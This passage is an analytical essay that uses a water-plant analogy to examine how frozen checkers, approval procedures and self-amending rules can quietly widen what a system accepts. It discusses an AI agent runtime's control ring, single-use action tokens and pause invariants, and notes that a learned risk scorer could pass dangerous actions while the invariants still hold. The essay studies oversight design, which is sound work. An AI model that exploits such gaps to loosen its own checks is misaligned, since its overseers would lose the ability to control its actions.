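They set the threshold at 3 using readings from lamp-treated batches that the checker had counted as disinfected. They also scrapped half the chlorine pumps because the pumps seemed unnecessary. In the third year, they discovered that the lamp fails to kill a common parasite.

Removing the lamp's bridge principle makes every proof that relies on it fail. It makes no new batch releasable, because taking away an assumption never creates a proof. But the sensor's rule does not mention the lamp, so proofs that use the sensor's rule carry no "lamp" tag and still pass. The sensor's threshold may be wrong, because the batches used to set it may have contained the parasite. The engineers will find this out only if the sensor's approval file lists the earlier approvals that its evidence relied on.

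They could instead restore the specification saved just before the lamp's approval. That would remove the sensor's rule too, along with every unrelated term approved since, and people would have to review each of those terms again. Neither method brings back the pumps. With half its chlorine capacity gone, the plant may be unable to supply the town without the lamp, and may keep using a rule its engineers no longer believe. If the approvers want to be able to withdraw the lamp, the plant has to keep the old pumps working, and the approvers should subtract that expense from the lamp's savings before they sign.

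## Whether an extension procedure unfreezes the checker

Suppose the designers promised a town official a frozen checker, and the official visits the plant after several approvals. The engineers say that nobody has edited the program, and the official replies that the plant now releases water the checker would once have held. Both statements are true. They disagree because they understood "frozen" differently when they agreed to it.

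### Five things that could stay fixed

The designers could freeze the code that reads proofs. They could also freeze which statements in the original vocabulary have a proof of any length, or which actions the plant accepts in practice, given its limit on proof length. They could freeze the meanings of the original terms, including which instruments supply their values. And they could freeze the extension procedure itself, the rule for making changes.

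Keeping only the program text fixed guarantees little. The engineers could rewire the chlorine meter so that it reads 6 milligrams per litre whenever the lamp has delivered a dose of 40. A batch that contains no chlorine and stands for a minute would then have a recorded product of 6, and the old program would prove from the old axiom that the batch is disinfected. The engineers would have changed the meaning of *c* without changing the code or the axioms.

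The table shows what each route changes, assuming that route's conditions are met. For example, a replacement checker needs a proved fidelity claim.

| Route | Program text | Provable statements in the original vocabulary | Actions accepted in practice | Meaning of the original terms | Rule for making changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Same | Same | Can grow, if shorter proofs now fit the limit | Same | Same |
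| Replacement checker | Changes | Same | Usually grow, but can shrink | Same | Same, if the new program cannot alter it |
| Approved bridge principle | Same | Grow once readings arrive | Grow | Same on paper, though approvers may have to settle what a term meant | Same |
| Restatement of an original term | Same | Can stay the same, sentence for sentence | Can grow or shrink | Changes | Same, unless the rule uses the restated term |

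Even a definition can change what the plant does. It makes no new statements provable, but it can shorten a proof to fit within the million-step limit, as Cook's new variables did for the batches and tanks.

Other harmless additions have the same effect. If the axioms prove that every batch passed through at least one tank, the proposer may want a function, tank(*x*), that picks one such tank for each batch. Logicians call this a Skolem function. The axioms don't settle which tank it picks when there are several, so it is not a definition, but adding it proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. According to *Efficient elimination of Skolem functions in LKh* (2019), general methods for removing Skolem functions from proofs take at least exponential time, though polynomial time is enough in a theory that can encode finite functions. The plant's arithmetic can encode them, but a proof of 300,000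 steps would exceed the limit if it grew even fourfold.

None of this matters if the official cares about authority. But if the official was relying on the limit to keep large plans out, the checker could apply the limit to each proof's size with every definition written out. A program can calculate that size without writing out the full proof.

### The checker and its approvers as one larger checker

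Critics of extension procedures argue that any such procedure unfreezes the checker. Once people can approve new rules, whether a batch passes depends on both the program and the approvers, so together they are the real checker. This larger checker can accept anything the approvers could be persuaded to sign, so a proposer that cannot find a proof from the chlorine axiom can instead try to get two tired engineers to approve a new rule.

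*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, the source of the program-repair experiment, defines terms that make this argument exact. Lu calls each submission a record and separates the records a checker may read from those it would accept. The "support" in force, meaning any permissions or extra data the interface allows, determines which records the checker may read. A checker's *native reach*, *L*, is the set of tasks for which it accepts some record under the default support. Its *closure frontier*, *F*, is the set of tasks for which it accepts some record under at least one support that its interface permits. The interface permits the default support, so *L* is always contained in *F*.

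Lu illustrates the difference with programs that have six true-or-false inputs. Each of the 64 tasks is to determine whether an odd number of the inputs in a particular subset are true. A program is a list of inputs, and it solves a task only if it lists exactly the inputs in that task's subset. The interface limits how many inputs a program may list.

| Default limit | Highest limit permitted | Native reach | Frontier |
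|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 task | 42 tasks |
| 3 | 3 | 42 tasks | 42 tasks |
| 4 | 4 | 57 tasks | 57 tasks |

Raising the default limit from 0 to 3 adds 41 tasks to the native reach but does not move the frontier, because anyone could already ask for a limit of 3. Raising the highest limit to 4 moves the frontier as well.

At the plant, the tasks are batches, a record is a proof with its premises, and the support is a list of approved rules beyond the original axioms. Under refusal, the only permitted list is empty, so a batch with no chlorine is outside both the native reach and the frontier. If the plant permits any list its engineers have signed, that batch is in the frontier from the day the designers freeze the checker, even if nobody has built a lamp yet. When the engineers sign the lamp's rule, the batch enters the native reach and the frontier does not change. The engineers can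 say they stayed within limits fixed at the start, and the official can say the plant's everyday behaviour has changed.

The engineers' point matters little if the frontier was enormous from the start. The frontier depends on every support the interface would permit, including a signed rule that moonlight disinfects water. Unless the extension procedure includes a test that a program can run and that such a rule would fail, the frontier may contain every batch in the plant. Lu's definitions also require that a checker never accept a wrong answer under any permitted support. A plant that trusts signatures meets this requirement only if its engineers would never sign a false rule, and nobody can prove that.

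Lu's containment theorem states when a new checker stays within an old one's frontier. Let *S* be the old checker and *T* the new one, with the same standard of correctness for both. Suppose that

1. for every task, *S* would accept any record that *T* would accept, and
2. *S* may read, under some permitted support, every record that *T* reads by default.

Then *L*(*T*) is contained in *F*(*S*). Take any task in *L*(*T*). By default, *T* reads some record for this task and accepts it. By condition 2, *S* may read that record too, and by condition 1, *S* would accept it. So the task is in *F*(*S*).

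Lu describes the theorem as elementary and uses it as a diagnostic. If the new checker handles a task outside the old frontier, every record it uses to do so is one the old checker could never have read or would not have accepted. For a plant that began with refusal and later admitted the lamp, that record is the proof that uses the bridge principle, which the old checker could not read under any permitted list.

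The frontier can also move when the set of provable statements stays the same. The year-long pumping schedule has a proof in the original vocabulary, but the proof is too long for the old checker ever to read. If the designers made no provision for replacements, the faster program takes the plant outside the old frontier without making any new statement provable. If they did provide for replacements, the same program was within the frontier all along. Lu notes that a new version can leave the previous version's frontier while staying inside a larger, fixed system that contains both. The larger system may then be frozen even though the checker inside it is not.

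### Moving a check from one part to another

The engineers might answer the critics by keeping the approvers outside the checker. A clerk would compare each proof's premises with the signed rules, and the checker would read whatever the clerk passed on. The engineers could then say that approvals affect only the clerk's rulebook.

A guard is a test that a program can run on a task and its record. Lu's result on guard transfer shows that a checker has the same native reach and frontier whether it applies the guard before reading the record or after reading it but before accepting it. The order doesn't matter because a record succeeds only if it passes every test.

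This can mislead an auditor who examines the parts separately. Suppose a task has two possible records, *a* and *b*, and three versions of a checker all pass *a* and fail *b*. The first version reads only *a*, and its acceptance rule would accept only *a*. The second also reads only *a*, but its rule would accept either record, so the auditor reports that the rule has become looser. The programmers then move the test for *a* into the rule, so that the third version reads both records and accepts only *a*. The auditor now reports that the rule matches the original and that the checker reads more than it used to.

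Lu also proves that if a description of how a checker treats a record stays the same under all such moves, it can depend only on whether the checker both reads and accepts the record. So untouched code does not prove that a plant's checker is still frozen, nor does an edit to the code prove that the checker's authority has grown. The official has to follow batches along the whole route, including both the clerk and the program.

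### Prohibitions that no approval can lift

Defenders of extension procedures can reply that the larger checker does not have to accept everything its approvers would sign. The designers can prevent the approvers from authorizing some outcomes by keeping every original prohibition in its original terms and using new terms only as further evidence.

Suppose the plant's designers had included an upper limit on chlorine. The acceptance rule would then be to release a batch *x* only if

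*c*(*x*) ≤ 4, and the checker has a proof of disinfected(*x*).

The approvers can admit new terms and principles that help prove "disinfected", but they cannot change the test on *c*. The limit is a guard on every record under every list of approved rules, so no batch above 4 milligrams per litre is in the frontier. The batch with 40 milligrams, which the plant's original checker approved, would stay in the tank even if the approvers signed every rule the proposer wrote.

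If the checker applies the limit by requiring a proof of "*c*(*x*) ≤ 4" and lets the proof use approved rules, one contradiction among those rules will make the statement provable for every batch. Comparing the meter's reading directly with 4 avoids this problem. For a prohibition that needs some reasoning, the checker can require a proof that uses only the original axioms.

The lamp is a harder test. Tank 1 has no chlorine, but its dose of 45 easily passes the limit, so "disinfected" follows from the bridge principle and the plant releases the water. If the bridge principle is false, people fall ill. The original specification did guard against this harm by prohibiting the release of water without a proof that it is disinfected, and that prohibition remains in force unchanged. But no instrument measures "disinfected", so the prohibition is only as reliable as the principles from which the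 checker may derive the word.

The designers could instead have used measurements and prohibited the release of any batch with a product below 6. No approval could then weaken the protection against germs. But the lamp could never replace any chlorine, so this rule amounts to refusing the lamp.

A less strict prohibition can do better. Suppose the original rule prohibited releasing any batch with less than 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The proposer's first lamp plan, with 1 milligram per litre for 2 minutes and a dose of 40, satisfies that rule, but tank 1 does not. The approvers could then admit the lamp, and every batch would still carry some chlorine into the pipes, however they interpreted "disinfected". But the designers would have had to think about the pipes before freezing the checker, when chlorine was the only treatment and they had little reason to.

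So the larger-checker argument is overstated. The approvers can't authorise just anything, because a fixed prohibition limits them, but it covers only harms that the designers foresaw and could express in measurements.

### When an original term is restated

Even a prohibition on a measured quantity can fail if someone changes what the term means. Suppose the plant's meter counts both a strong disinfectant and a weak one as chlorine, and the plant replaces it with a meter that counts only the strong one. A batch with 3 milligrams of the strong disinfectant and 30 of the weak one now has a *c* of 3, which is within the limit of 4. With the old meter, *c* would have been 33 and the checker would have rejected the batch. The prohibition's wording hasn't changed, and the checker still applies it correctly, but to a different quantity.

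Restating what "disinfected" means is even easier to overlook. The same proofs could pass, and the plant's log would look the same, whether the town takes the word to cover only the tank or the pipes as well.

The containment theorem does not help here because it compares checkers that share a standard of correctness. Lu points out that changing the goal changes that standard, so comparing the old and new checkers requires first relating their standards explicitly.

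Lu also proves a small result about checkers that cannot determine which of two goals people intend. To never be wrong under either goal, such a checker must accept only answers that are correct under both. If a question has no such answer, the checker must accept none. Suppose the town asks the plant to label every tank "disinfected" or "not disinfected". If a tank has had only the lamp's treatment, one meaning of "disinfected" requires the first label and the other requires the second, so the checker has to leave the tank unlabelled until it can determine which meaning the town intends.

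One answer from the town would be enough, so people need not stay involved in every later decision. Lu adds that the answer has to come from a person only if that person is the sole source of the information. But some source still has to supply it, because better search and cleverer proofs will not reveal what the town meant.

A restatement is therefore closer to writing a new specification than to extending the old one. The plant should review every earlier approval and prohibition that uses the term. It cannot rely on a program to detect all restatements, because replacing a meter or changing how people use a word may leave no trace in the checker's files.

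### Invariants across six releases

Whether a system's original rules can survive as it grows is partly an empirical question. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) follows Antahkarana, an open runtime for AI agents, through six releases. A component called the control ring judges each action an agent proposes. If it allows the action, it issues a single-use token for that action, and the parts of the software that act on the outside world do nothing without a matching token. Each new feature has to pass tests written before the feature, and all earlier tests run again with every change.

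Over the six releases, the runtime gained long-term memory, tools that agents use in parallel, a system for running many agents at once, and a loop that improves its own capabilities. The number of tests grew from 122 to 563. Soni reports that six original invariants (INV-1 to INV-6) held throughout unchanged. One release added three features and needed no new invariant.

The evidence is much more detailed for three of the six. Soni searched all 291 reachable states of a small model and found no action without a valid token, no action after a supervisor had paused or stopped an agent, and no token used twice. Soni labels these properties INV-1, INV-4 and INV-5, but the labels do not match the paper's own list of six standing invariants, where the fourth item is about using hashes in place of sensitive content and the fifth is about optional features. To show that the search could detect a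 fault, Soni also ran it on three deliberately broken models and found violations after 4, 8 and 5 steps.

Searching the same small model again will give the same result, however much the software around it grows. Evidence about growth has to come from the tests on the real code and from a check that replays records of the software's behaviour through the model. The check fails if the model does not allow them. Soni reports that a million synthetic records passed and that the check rejected a deliberately illegal one.

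Antahkarana's rule for changes resembles fixed prohibitions with extensible evidence, but is stricter. The system may tighten its own policy, but a person must approve any loosening. New detectors of risky content can raise the risk reported to the control ring, but never lower it. The format for policy proposals has terms for things like thresholds and blocked categories, but none for the components that judge the proposals. In a demonstration, the system became more cautious by lowering its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59.

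Under the same rule, the plant could use its dose meter to stop a batch that had received too little light, but not to reduce chlorine unless a person agreed. The study therefore supports the claim that a system can take on new features and new reasons for caution while keeping its core restrictions. It offers little evidence about the lamp, which is useful only if it lets the plant release water it would otherwise hold.

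The core invariant, INV-1, also depends on a term whose meaning can change. It requires an "allow" verdict before any action, but that verdict depends on a risk score from a learned component outside the 291-state model. If a later release scored dangerous actions low enough to allow them, they would still carry valid tokens, and INV-1 would still hold as written. Soni acknowledges that the model leaves out the learned scoring, that all the results come from the project's own tests, and that success over six releases proves nothing about later ones.

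### Whether the amendment rule may amend itself

A fixed prohibition lasts only as long as the rule that protects it. Suppose the plant's extension procedure requires three signatures and applies to every file, including the one that defines the procedure. Three engineers, short of time, reduce the requirement to one signature. A year later, one of them raises the chlorine limit from 4 to 40 with a single signature, and both changes follow the procedure in force at the time.

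Constitutional lawyers have long argued about whether such a change is possible. In 1969 the Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that an amendment clause cannot validly amend itself. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out his reasoning step by step. The old clause makes an amendment valid if and only if it meets a certain condition, and people meet that condition to adopt a new clause with a different one. The new clause is supposed to follow from the old but contradicts it, and no valid argument leads from consistent premises to a conclusion that contradicts one of them. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, discusses Bulygin's reply that the two clauses do not conflict because they belong to constitutions in force at different times. Ross's own solution was an unwritten higher rule that nobody can amend. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American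 Constitutional Law*, observes that 47 of the 50 American states have amended their amendment clauses anyway, and concludes that these changes are law because citizens and officials accept them. The same power could be used to undo protected clauses. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish the federal state, but it does not explicitly protect the clause that forbids them, so some scholars would allow legislators to repeal that clause first and the federation afterwards. Da Silva (2004), in *A Fossilised Constitution?*, rejects this, arguing that a body whose power comes from a higher authority cannot change the limits of that power.

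Whatever the answer for constitutions, a program will apply whichever rule is in its files. If the designers want their prohibitions to last, they have to keep the extension procedure from changing either the prohibitions or itself, much as Milawa's kernel keeps its switch command separate from the checkers it installs. They also have to prevent what Suber calls the see-saw method, in which one amendment rule changes another and the second then changes the first. Finally, they have to protect the meanings of the words in the rule, because a requirement for three engineers' signatures is useless if someone can redefine "engineer" to include the proposer's software.

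A rule that nobody can amend may also be a bad one. If the plant needs three signatures and has only two engineers left, it cannot approve anything, including a better rule. The town can still switch the plant off and install a different checker. No program can take that power away from the people who own the building, and they also have it under a policy of refusal. Replacing the checker does not undermine the freeze as long as the proposer cannot start the process and the town reviews the new checker's specification from the beginning, as it did with the old one.
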